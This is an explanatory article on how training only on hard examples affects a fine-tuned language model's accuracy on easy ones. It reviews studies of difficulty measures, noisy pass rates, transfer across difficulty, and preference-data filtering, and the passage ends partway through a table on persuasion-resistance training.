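# Why training only on hard examples can hurt performance on easy ones, and how to balance the two in fine-tuning

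## What counts as a hard example, and what hard-only training optimises

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Many developers select for difficulty by running the model on a large pool of problems, discarding the ones it already solves, and training on the rest. This saves computing time and often works, but it can also make the model worse at the easy problems left out of training, and sometimes at hard ones too.

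Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) documented one such case in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half from a single collection of mathematics problems, and had 51,581 after cleaning. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each question and removed every one that either model answered correctly, which left 24,496. They drew most of their final set of 1,000 questions from these. The other 384 came from sources they trusted enough to exempt from the filter. They then fine-tuned the same 32B model on the final set.

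On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, the original model solved 420 problems (84.0%) and the tuned model solved 463 (92.6%). Even if the tuned model solved all 80 problems that the original had missed, it must also have solved at least 383 of the other 420, so it failed on at most 37 problems that the original had solved.

Muennighoff's team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each successive piece of the target more likely. The model learns to reproduce the target even when it is wrong, which matters for hard problems. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the set of 1,000 to be correct.

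Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on several of its own attempts at each problem, called rollouts, instead of on target text. A program checks each rollout's final answer and scores it 1 or 0, and training makes the higher-scoring rollouts more probable. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used RLVR method, compares each rollout's score with the average for the same prompt, so a prompt where all rollouts succeed or all fail gives no reward gradient.

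That is the usual reason for filtering in RLVR. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) dropped every mathematics problem with a score of 100% or 0% after each pass through the data. They let solved problems back in with a probability of 1%, because the model "may forget how to solve them". *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a tighter filter, which keeps only instructions with one or two successes in five rollouts (a success rate above zero and no higher than 0.4).

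### Ways of measuring difficulty

Here, a hard example is one that the base model (the model before fine-tuning) usually gets wrong, and an easy example is one it usually gets right. Researchers measure difficulty numerically in several ways, and the results often conflict.

The measure of difficulty that needs the least compute is the model's loss on the target answer, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. It takes only one pass through the text. But a correct answer in unusual wording also has a high loss, and a single model's confidence can be badly calibrated. Some researchers instead track the model during training. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) combines several scores, including how fast a model learns an example and how often its answer flips from right to wrong.

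RLVR developers mostly measure difficulty by the pass rate, the share of rollouts that are correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines an example as hard if none of eight rollouts is correct, easy if all eight are, and medium otherwise. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, sorted about 78,000 open mathematics problems this way for gpt-oss-120b. The model never solved 6.3% of them, sometimes solved 12.2%, and solved the rest every time.

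These difficulty labels depend on the model and the token limit as much as on the problem. Lu and colleagues took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not always solve and found that switching to gpt-oss-120b moved 32.3% of them into a different category. Raising gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the hard share from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many problems had been labelled hard only because the model ran out of tokens.

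Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, pools the answers of many models. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each model *i* an ability θ and each question *j* a difficulty *b*, and fits both together:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. One extra unit of ability raises that chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak et al., 2025) fitted this formula to the public results of thousands of models. The resulting estimates are much steadier than one model's pass rate, but they describe what is hard for models in general, so the model a developer wants to train may solve a question rated hard.

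Other measures need no model answers. School grade level and expert ratings are the oldest, though they correlate only weakly with model error (about 0.34 on competition mathematics in *RIDE* (2025)). Muennighoff and colleagues used solution length, favouring questions with long reasoning on the assumption that these are harder. Kordi and colleagues found that the length of the reference answer correlated with difficulty at 0.56 on the MATH benchmark but at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Reference answers and reasoning traces are different texts, so this does not refute the assumption, but it is a reason to check it before relying on it outside mathematics.

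Finally, people can build a dataset to be difficult. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each question proposed for the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly.

### Why an example is hard

A model may score poorly on an example because the example requires more skill, but a low score alone doesn't establish that. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose reasons why some grade-school word problems are harder than others, then tested those reasons on held-out problems. Problems in which each step depends on the previous one were about 1.5 units harder on the Rasch scale than the others, enough to lower a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to about 18%.

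Problems with a faulty reference answer were estimated to be 3.7 units harder, enough to reduce a 50% chance of being marked correct to about 2%. They made up only 1% of the held-out problems, so this figure probably rests on very few cases. We would still expect such problems to look harder, because a capable model is marked wrong on nearly every question whose reference answer is wrong.

Selecting the examples a model fails also selects for bad labels. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and the model solves 90% of the rest. It fails 99 correctly labelled examples plus the 10 mislabelled ones, so the share of bad labels rises from 1% of the full set to about 9% of the failures. *Humanity's Last Exam* may be an extreme instance. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited its 2,500 questions, confirmed 668 as released, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Selection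 is surely not the only cause, since expert-level questions are hard to check and some of the faults were in the wording, but anyone who trains on a model's failures should expect a similar problem on a smaller scale.

The Rasch formula cannot separate hard questions from mislabelled ones, because difficulty is its only parameter for a question and a wrong answer key simply raises it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version that adds a ceiling on the probability that a model, however strong, matches the key. Stronger models do better on a hard but correctly labelled question, and its ceiling stays near 1, but they often do worse on a mislabelled one. Of the 200 questions this test ranked most suspect, a panel of strong models judged 95% to be mislabelled. *Magistral* (2025) describes a cruder check for training data, which drops a problem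 when most of the model's attempts agree on an answer other than the reference.

Examples can also be hard because they are rare. Besides mislabelled examples, *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) lists outliers and atypical cases, for which the remedy may be more examples of the same kind. Other examples are hard because somebody wrote them to fool a particular model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that such test sets lower scores for all models but tend to lower them most for the model used to build the set, so part of the difficulty disappears when the model changes.

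### Noise in the pass rate

Even with perfect labels, a pass rate from a few rollouts is a rough estimate. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, eight independent rollouts all fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the problem will often look impossible. If the model solves a problem nine times in ten, there is the same 43% chance that all eight rollouts succeed and the problem is dropped from training as mastered. The 43% falls to 19% with 16 rollouts and to 3% with 32. In general, *N* rollouts at pass rate *p* all have the same outcome with probability *p*ᴺ + (1−*p*)ᴺ. *CoScale-RL* (2026) uses this expression to calculate how many rollouts are wasted.

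Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how this affects a whole set of problems. From a pool of 1,023 mathematics problems, they labelled as hard those on which a small model's pass rate was 0.1 or lower. They then estimated the agreement between two independent labellings, defined as the number of problems in both hard sets divided by the number in either. Estimated agreement was 0.63 with eight rollouts per problem and 0.73 with sixteen, and reaching 0.90 would take about 242. Of 218 problems that had yielded no reward in at least one training run, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 tries.

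The noise may not harm training much. Chakma and colleagues compared two selection rules that removed very different amounts of usable signal (5.0% and 27.6%), and the resulting models differed by less than one point of accuracy. However, the experiment was too small to show whether a difference of that size was real.

Noise in the measured pass rates is a bigger problem for claims that fine-tuning damaged performance on easy examples. Suppose a developer takes problems with a true pass rate of 0.9 and keeps only those the model solved in all eight rollouts. Their recorded score is 100%, but the same model will score about 90% on them in a second run. A developer who fine-tunes between the two runs will report ten points of forgetting that never happened, and the hard set will show a false gain for the same reason. Scoring the base model on a fresh set of rollouts after the selection avoids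 both errors.

Results on single problems need the same care. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers a problem sampled 256 times before training and 256 times after. One success before and none after is very weak evidence of a loss, since a lone success would be equally likely to fall in either evaluation if training had changed nothing. Five successes before and none after would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

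### What the objective leaves out

A model's risk is its average loss over the examples it meets; error rate will do as a stand-in. Let *h* be the share of hard examples, with the base model fixing once and for all which examples count as hard. Then

$$R = (1-h)\,R_{\text{easy}} + h\,R_{\text{hard}}$$

In ordinary use, *h* has some natural value. In the corpus that Lu's team sorted, it would be between 6.3%, the share of problems the model never solved, and 18.5%, the share if the model also failed more often than not on every problem in the mixed group. At 6.3%, one extra point of easy error raises overall error as much as about 15 extra points of hard error. Hard-only training sets *h* = 1, so the easy term drops out.

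A third option is a worst-case objective, which minimises whichever of the two risks is larger. At the start this is the same as *h* = 1, because hard risk is larger by construction. If easy risk rises above hard risk, the objective switches to minimising easy risk. The invented figures below show how much the three objectives can differ.

| Model | Easy error | Hard error | Natural mix (*h* = 6.3%) | Worst case | Hard-only (*h* = 1) |
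|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 80% | **9.7%** | 80% | 80% |
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 21.9% | **50%** | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 45% | 59.1% | 60% | **45%** |

A different model does best on each objective. Model B is the best of the three on the hard-only objective, although it gets most easy problems wrong.

Whether training actually ends up at something like Model B depends on how the two kinds of example interact inside the network. A small training step moves the weights against the gradient of the hard risk. To a first approximation, easy risk then changes by

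$$\Delta R_{\text{easy}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla R_{\text{easy}} \cdot \nabla R_{\text{hard}}$$

where η is the step size. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, easy risk falls as well, with no easy example in the data. That is probably what happened on MATH500, where a habit of longer reasoning would help with most problems. If the gradients conflict, easy risk rises, and at *h* = 1 the objective contains nothing to push it back. Short training and small steps limit how far the model can drift, but they limit it by accident. Hard-only training permits harm to easy performance without guaranteeing it.

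### Three outcomes for easy performance

"Hard-only training hurts easy performance" can refer to different results. The strongest is a decline, where easy accuracy ends below the base model's. Kordi and colleagues saw this on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, when they fine-tuned models on the questions with the highest Rasch difficulty and tested them on those with the lowest. A weaker result is stagnation, where easy accuracy stays where it was. In the same experiment on ARC, a set of school science questions, easy accuracy barely changed.

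The last is a shortfall, where easy accuracy improves, but by less than it would have under training on a mixture. Comparing the model with its base cannot detect this; that requires a second training run on mixed data, with the same number of examples and steps, and an easy test set to score both models. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 randomly drawn questions, and it did clearly worse than their main model on AIME24. But AIME24 is a hard competition exam, and they also chose their main model's questions for variety of topic, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on the random set would have produced higher accuracy on easy problems.

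## How far supervised fine-tuning at one difficulty carries over to another

If hard and easy examples change the weights in similar ways, training on the hard ones should raise accuracy on both. Kordi and colleagues tested how often that happens in supervised fine-tuning. They used six benchmarks, namely ARC, BBH, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU-Pro, MATH and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries). They sorted the questions in each benchmark by Rasch difficulty and split them into ten bins of equal size, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest). For each of seven models, they fine-tuned a fresh copy on each bin, tested it on the other nine, and subtracted the accuracy of the untuned model. Four of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and three were from the Llama 3 family (1 to 8 billion).

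Most of the gains were in bins next to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest questions improved on other easy questions, but the gains shrank quickly as the questions got harder, and performance was poor from bin 5 upward. When training and test difficulty were far enough apart, accuracy fell below that of the untuned model, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. The clearest case was the drop, described earlier, on BBH's easy questions after training only on hard ones.

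There were exceptions. On ARC, training on any one bin barely changed accuracy on the others. On GSM8K, gains carried over moderately well for the Qwen models, but for the Llama models, training on most bins didn't improve accuracy on the others. Both model families had the same questions and bins, so the difference must come from the models.

The bins varied a lot in size, and each bin served as both a training set and a test set. The last column below gives the sampling error of a single score, assuming 80% accuracy.

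| Benchmark | Questions | Questions per bin | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 756 | about 76 | 4.6 points |
| ARC | 1,170 | 117 | 3.7 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | about 132 | 3.5 points |
| MATH | 1,324 | about 132 | 3.5 points |
| BBH | 5,250 | 525 | 1.7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | about 1,203 | 1.2 points |

A three-point change in one cell is weak evidence on MuSR and stronger evidence on MMLU-Pro. Kordi's team also used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The overall pattern is more believable than any one cell because it recurs across models and benchmarks.

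Mislabelled questions probably don't explain the drop after training on hard questions. The team checked the hardest bins by hand and found no systematic mislabelling; GSM8K's hardest bin had five bad labels, under 4%. The wording of the target answers is a more serious concern. When the team trained on the solutions that come with MATH, every model fell well below its starting accuracy. They got usable results only after replacing those solutions with correct ones sampled from Qwen and Llama models. SFT can therefore damage a model through unfamiliar wording alone, so a drop after training on hard questions may not be caused by their difficulty.

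### The best difficulty depends on the amount of data

For their first comparison in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted three collections of worked solutions by length, treating longer solutions as harder. They cut each collection into thirds and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one third at a time.

| Training collection | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
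|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math-94k | MATH500 | 61.1% | **68.3%** | 61.7% |
| OpenMath (200,000 examples) | MATH500 | **71.7%** | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience (200,000 examples) | MMLU | **53.4%** | 53.0% | 41.2% |

Training on the hard third never gave the best score, and on science it scored 12 points below the best third. The science gap is the least certain to reflect difficulty, because Kordi's team found that outside mathematics, longer answers can go with easier questions. The table compares the thirds only with one another, so it can show that one did worse than another but not that training lowered performance below the base model's.

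Liu's team then varied difficulty and quantity together. They sorted OpenMath solutions into seven length ranges, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000, and trained on 1,000 to 128,000 examples from one range at a time. For each quantity, average accuracy on three mathematics tests peaked at an intermediate length, and the peak moved towards longer solutions as the amount of data grew. Consistent with this, a related experiment found that removing the longest 10% of examples helped when data was scarce, while removing the shortest 10% helped when it was plentiful.

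The result doesn't depend on measuring difficulty by length. When difficulty was measured by the base model's loss, the best range rose from 0.6–0.8 with little data to 1.2–1.4 with more. When it was measured by the failure rate of a much larger, 72-billion-parameter model, the best range rose from 0–25% to 25–50%, which still excludes the problems that the larger model usually failed. The pattern also held for a Llama model and for science questions.

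In the OpenMath experiments, dataset size is still confounded with the number of updates. The team made a single pass through the data in batches of 64, so 1,000 examples gave about 16 updates and 128,000 gave 2,000. Hard examples may just need more updates. Liu and colleagues report that training loss had converged in all their experiments, which counts against this explanation, but training longer on the small sets would test it more directly.

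For tighter control, they used iGSM, a program that generates word problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with 2 to 8 operations and treated the result as the base model. They then fine-tuned each copy of it on 5,000 or 10,000 problems with the same number of operations (6, 10 or 14) and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations.

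Training on relatively easy problems raised accuracy on easy tests and lowered it on harder ones. Training on a small set of very hard problems lowered accuracy at every test difficulty. The training loss had converged, so the model had fitted its training problems without learning to solve new ones of the same kind. With more data, accuracy on hard tests began to recover.

This is unusually clean evidence that training only on hard examples can hurt performance on easy ones. A program generated the problems and their solutions in a uniform style, so wrong answers or odd wording are unlikely to explain the drop.

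### The generalization gap and the extrapolation gap

Liu and colleagues explain these results with two quantities. The *generalization gap* is the performance a model loses because it trained on a finite sample of the training distribution. A model with a large generalization gap does well on its training problems and badly on new ones of the same difficulty. The *extrapolation gap* is the performance it loses because the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Harder data tends to widen the generalization gap. If the test includes hard problems, harder data also narrows the extrapolation gap, so an intermediate training difficulty works best.

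They connect the two gaps to a PAC-Bayes bound, a standard kind of result in learning theory that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* training examples,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pre}})+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\frac{5}{2}\ln n+8}{2n-1}} + C\cdot\mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{test}},D_{\text{train}})$$

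The left side is the expected test loss. The first term on the right is the average training loss, which is low once training has converged.

The square-root term limits the generalization gap. *C* is the largest loss an example can have. The KL divergence measures how far fine-tuning has moved the probability distribution over the model's weights from π_pre, before training, to π_train, after it. A larger move makes the bound looser, and more examples make it tighter. The logarithms and the 8 matter little at realistic sizes.

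The last term bounds the extrapolation gap. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and training distributions give to the same set of examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It doesn't depend on *n*, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

This example uses invented numbers to show why the best difficulty changes. Suppose easy data needs a small change to the model (KL = 100) but differs a lot from the test data (TV = 0.5), while hard data needs a large change (KL = 1,000) but is closer to the test data (TV = 0.2). With *C* = 1 and δ = 0.05, the two terms add up as follows.

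| Training examples | Easy data | Hard data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 + 0.50 = **0.75** | 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 + 0.50 = 0.58 | 0.23 + 0.20 = **0.43** |
| 100,000 | 0.03 + 0.50 = 0.53 | 0.07 + 0.20 = **0.27** |

This is an illustration, not a prediction. For a real language model, the KL term may well be large enough to push the upper bound above *C*, in which case the bound rules nothing out. The mathematics also doesn't imply that hard data moves the model further, a step that Liu and colleagues call interpretive.

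The bound is also uninformative when training uses only hard examples and the test only easy ones, which is the case that matters most here. The distributions don't overlap, so TV is 1 and the last term alone equals the maximum loss. The bound is a little more useful for a mixed test. If *h* is again the share of hard examples in the test and *m* is their share in training, with the same kinds of example at each level, then TV = |*m* − *h*|. Training only on hard examples for a test with 6.3% hard examples gives a TV of 0.937, and adding easy examples to the training set lowers it.

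### Whether small bins explain the weak transfer

Kordi's team trained on between 76 and 1,203 examples at a time. Liu's team used at least 1,000 in the OpenMath experiments and found that hard data does worst in small quantities. Some of the decline on BBH, where each bin had 525 questions, may therefore have come from having too little hard data and would shrink with more, though neither team tested this.

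Kordi's team also tried two smaller benchmarks, IFEval and GPQA-Extended, with fewer than 55 examples per bin. The models showed no meaningful sign of learning the tasks, which suggests that bin size matters when bins are this small.

But training set size can't be the whole explanation, because gains carried over better on GSM8K (for Qwen) with 132 examples per bin than on MMLU-Pro with 1,203. Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two studies, because a BBH target can be a single word such as "False", while a long OpenMath solution runs to thousands of tokens. BBH is a collection of quite different tasks, so its hardest bins may hold different tasks from its easiest ones. A model trained on the hardest bins would then be losing one skill while learning another, and more data might make that worse.

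MMLU-Pro is large enough to test, with little compute, whether the effect of training on hard questions on easy-question performance changes with the number of training questions. One could train on 76, 300 and 1,203 questions from its hardest bin while keeping the number of updates fixed. None of the 2026 studies discussed here does this.

### Easy training data for hard tests

An earlier study reached a much more optimistic conclusion about transfer, at least from easy to hard. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much of the benefit of hard training data a developer could get from easy data. They scored everything on hard test questions and computed the *supervision gap recovered*:

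$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after easy data} - \text{accuracy with no data}}{\text{accuracy after hard data} - \text{accuracy with no data}}$$

Across four question-answering datasets, fine-tuning on easy data usually gave between 70% and 100% of the improvement that fine-tuning on hard data gave.

The evidence is firm for only one of the four datasets. For Llama-2-70b with examples in its prompt, the estimate was 96% ± 10 points on ARC, sorted by school grade. It was 79% ± 60 on GSM8K, 97% ± 59 on college-level science and mathematics, and 72% ± 93 on the trivia set StrategyQA. The ratio is unstable because its denominator is often small. On ARC as a whole, ten randomly chosen prompt examples raised accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8%, and one point of accuracy would shift a ratio with that gain as its denominator by about 17 points.

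The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hase's team mostly used very light training. Many of their results come from placing eight or ten examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights and so can't cause lasting forgetting. When they fine-tuned the model, they used 160 examples and generally about 12 updates. They suggest that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, which could happen equally well at any difficulty. They also mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as grade level, and Kordi's team found that questions that are hard for people are often easy for models. A "hard" set chosen by grade level may therefore not be much harder for the model than the easy one.

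Hase and colleagues also found that transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test data grew. On college-level questions, the share of the gap recovered fell from 74% with eighth-grade science examples to 57% with third-grade ones. On easy tests, training on hard examples worked better for some datasets and training on easy examples worked better for others.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" bases its strongest practical argument for easy data on label errors. It simulated hard data with twice the label error rate of easy data, and found that training on easy data gave better accuracy on hard questions once the easy data's error rate reached about 10%. This result matters to anyone choosing between clean easy data and hard data with doubtful labels.

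Transfer across difficulty may also depend on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler instances of its tasks and tested them on more complex ones. Every method tried except plain SFT improved accuracy on the complex instances, and GRPO did best. So the narrow transfer that Kordi's team found may be partly due to SFT. Researchers also disagree about difficulty in reinforcement learning, where Pikus and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains from the hardest examples.

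### Hard training data for easier questions

Training on hard data has the best chance of carrying over to easy problems when each hard problem contains an easier one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built a benchmark of such pairs. For example, an easy question might ask how many bedrooms two houses have. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows, which requires working out the number of bedrooms first.

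They measured a *consistency score*, the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly given that it has answered the hard one correctly. For pairs with success probabilities *P*(*aᵢ*) on the easy question and *P*(*bᵢ*) on the hard one,

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the share of hard ones (those with more reasoning steps) and repeating each mixture with three random seeds. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard problems alone and gave the best result.

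Consistency can rise while accuracy on easy questions falls, because the score gives most weight to pairs whose hard question the model is most likely to solve. For example, a model might be tested on two pairs, solving each easy question 90% of the time and each hard one 50% of the time. Its consistency is 0.90. If training changes the easy probabilities to 100% and 60%, and the corresponding hard ones to 90% and 10%, consistency rises to 0.96, but average easy accuracy falls to 80% and average hard accuracy stays at 50%. Nothing suggests this happened to Llama3-8B, but a developer worried about easy performance should measure easy accuracy directly.

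The advantage of the 80/20 mixture has a loose parallel in on-policy distillation, in which a model makes its own attempts and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that training on a broad mixture generally worked better than training on either very hard mathematics or grade-school problems.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, give the strongest recent evidence for training on hard data. They varied the names and numbers in word-problem templates, keeping the logic the same, to find versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got wrong. They divided these failures into three groups by how much the model's response differed from its usual correct ones, and fine-tuned on one group at a time.

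| Training data | Full test | Mildest failures | Middle failures | Worst failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mildest failures | 72.9% | **78.2%** | 60.2% | 36.8% |
| Middle failures | 81.1% | 75.9% | **85.7%** | 53.4% |
| Worst failures | **83.0%** | 73.7% | **85.7%** | **85.7%** |

Training on the worst failures gave the best overall accuracy. Its accuracy on the mildest failures was only 4.5 points lower than that from training on them directly. This is a difference of six problems if each group held 133 test problems, which seems likely from the percentages.

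However, all three training sets are hard-only in the sense used here, because the model had failed every problem in them. The last three columns exclude problems the model could already solve, but a rough calculation can estimate the tuned models' accuracy on those. The tuned model in the bottom row solved about 82% of the earlier failures. If that rate also holds for the 30.7% of the full test that the original model failed, those problems account for about 25 of the tuned model's 83 points. The other 58 must come from the 69.3% that the original model had solved, so the tuned model solved only about 84% of those. The same calculation gives 79% for training on the mildest failures.

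Some of this may be the false forgetting described earlier, because the group contains only problems the original model got right. Still, the model probably failed around one in six of the problems it used to solve. A developer looking only at overall accuracy would have missed this, because overall accuracy rose by almost 14 points.

Gains on hard problems can also extend to problems that don't share a template with the training data. *Projected Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 501 MATH problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts, and found that the gains carried over to hard problems from other benchmarks. This result doesn't show how the training affects performance on easy problems.

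For images, training only on hard examples hurt accuracy when the test images differed in style from the training photographs. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on equal-sized sets of photographs that the model got right in all eight attempts (easy), some of them (medium) or none (hard). With the 7-billion-parameter model, hard-only training raised accuracy on ordinary test photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects. Medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on photographs and 1.4 points on ImageNet-R. The effects were much smaller on a second task, finding a described object in a picture. Bad labels among the hard photographs may account for part of the damage.

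### Difficult preference pairs

The studies discussed so far train a model to reproduce or reach a correct answer. Developers also train models on preferences, where each example is a prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this stage as a reference. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that including the most difficult examples makes the trained model worse.

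They measured difficulty by training on half of the data and computing the DPO loss on the other half:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred response, *y_l* the rejected one, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. If training on the other half has not affected a pair, the loss for that pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. A higher loss means that training on the other half has pushed the model towards the rejected response, so the most difficult pairs can be ones that conflict with the rest of the data.

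Across four models and two datasets, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs beat training on all of them. With Mistral-7B, an improved version of this filter raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%. Models trained on the filtered data tend to write longer answers, which judges often favour, but most of the gain remained after correcting for length (15.1% to 27.1%). These are overall win rates, so they don't show whether the difficult pairs hurt performance on easy prompts or hard ones.

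Gao's team tested several explanations. Changing the learning rate didn't help. To test for forgetting, they mixed randomly drawn pairs into every batch while moving from easy pairs to difficult ones, but that didn't help either. This is evidence against the idea that a few easy examples can repair the damage from hard ones, at least in DPO.

They also reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, saw no improvement, and concluded that mislabelling was not the main cause. This test is weaker than it looks, because if 30% of those pairs were mislabelled, reversing all of them would leave 70% mislabelled. A more selective correction, which used a separate reward model to find the bad labels, is better evidence for their conclusion because it brought only small gains (12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral-7B).

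They favor the explanation that difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn. In Qwen2.5 models, the best cutoff rose with model size, from keeping the easiest 64% of pairs at 3 billion parameters to keeping the easiest 81% at 14 billion. Liu and colleagues similarly found that in SFT, a stronger base model benefited from a wider range of difficulties. A filter tuned for one model may therefore discard useful data when applied to a larger one.

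## How selecting a model's errors distorts the patterns in the data

Training only on the examples a model gets wrong can mislead a model of any capacity, because those examples are not a random sample of the task. A feature that usually indicates the right answer indicates the wrong one more often among the errors, and wrong labels are also more common there, so a model can fit the data perfectly and still learn something false about the task. Gao and colleagues give a different explanation for the harm from difficult preference pairs, which they attribute to the limits of what a model can learn.

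### A useful feature that reverses

Suppose a model has to sort messages into two equally common classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. It can use two features, which also take the values +1 and −1. A shortcut *s*, such as the presence of a certain word, matches the label in 90% of cases. A second feature *t* matches it in 80%. The two features are independent given the label, so *t* is equally likely to match the label whether or not *s* does.

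Here, a case is hard if the shortcut fails and easy if it works. Hard cases naturally make up a share *h* = 0.1 of the data. A developer who oversamples them raises *h*, and the shortcut then matches the label in only a fraction 1 − *h* of the training cases. The second feature still matches the label in 80% of the training cases, because it is equally reliable on easy and hard cases.

A feature that matches the label with probability *p* shifts the log-odds by ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) towards the class it indicates. For the second feature this weight is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The classes are equally common, so the total is

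$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid s,t)}{P(y=-1\mid s,t)} = s\,\ln\frac{1-h}{h} + t\,\ln 4$$

The best rule predicts the class with positive log-odds, so the feature with the larger absolute weight determines the prediction. That feature is the shortcut when (1−*h*)/*h* is above 4, which means *h* is below 0.2. The shortcut's weight falls to zero at *h* = 0.5 and is negative beyond that, making the shortcut evidence for the opposite class. Above *h* = 0.8, (1−*h*)/*h* is below 1/4 and the shortcut's weight is again larger than ln 4 in absolute value, so the shortcut determines the prediction again.

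| Hard share in training | Best rule | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy | Overall accuracy at *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Follow the shortcut | **100%** | 0% | **90%** |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Follow the second feature | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Above 0.8 | Reverse the shortcut | 0% | **100%** | 10% |

The best rule changes abruptly as the share of hard cases in training grows. At 75% hard cases, it gets 80% of easy cases right, and at 85% it gets none right. Hard-only training also doesn't require the model to learn the second feature, because reversing the shortcut already fits every example. A mixture would work better for a developer who wanted the model to stop relying on the shortcut, and an objective that protects the worse-off group would also lead to the middle rule.

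The reversal doesn't depend on these numbers. When a classifier chooses between two classes, the rule "do the opposite of the base model" is right on every example the base model got wrong, and wrong on every example it got right. With many classes or free text, a wrong answer has no single opposite, so the damage should be less complete. Fine-tuning also starts from the base model and often stops well short of the best rule for its data. The example therefore shows which direction hard-only training pushes a model, but not how far a real model will move.

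### Models trained only to hold their ground

A similar reversal has appeared in language models. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built dialogues in which another speaker disputes an answer to a trivia question. In half of the test dialogues, the disputed answer is right and the model should keep it, while in the other half it is wrong and the other speaker offers the right one. The researchers trained some models only on dialogues where the model should resist, and others on equal numbers of both kinds.

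| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | **65.6%** |
| | Resist-only | **64.7%** | 22.4% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
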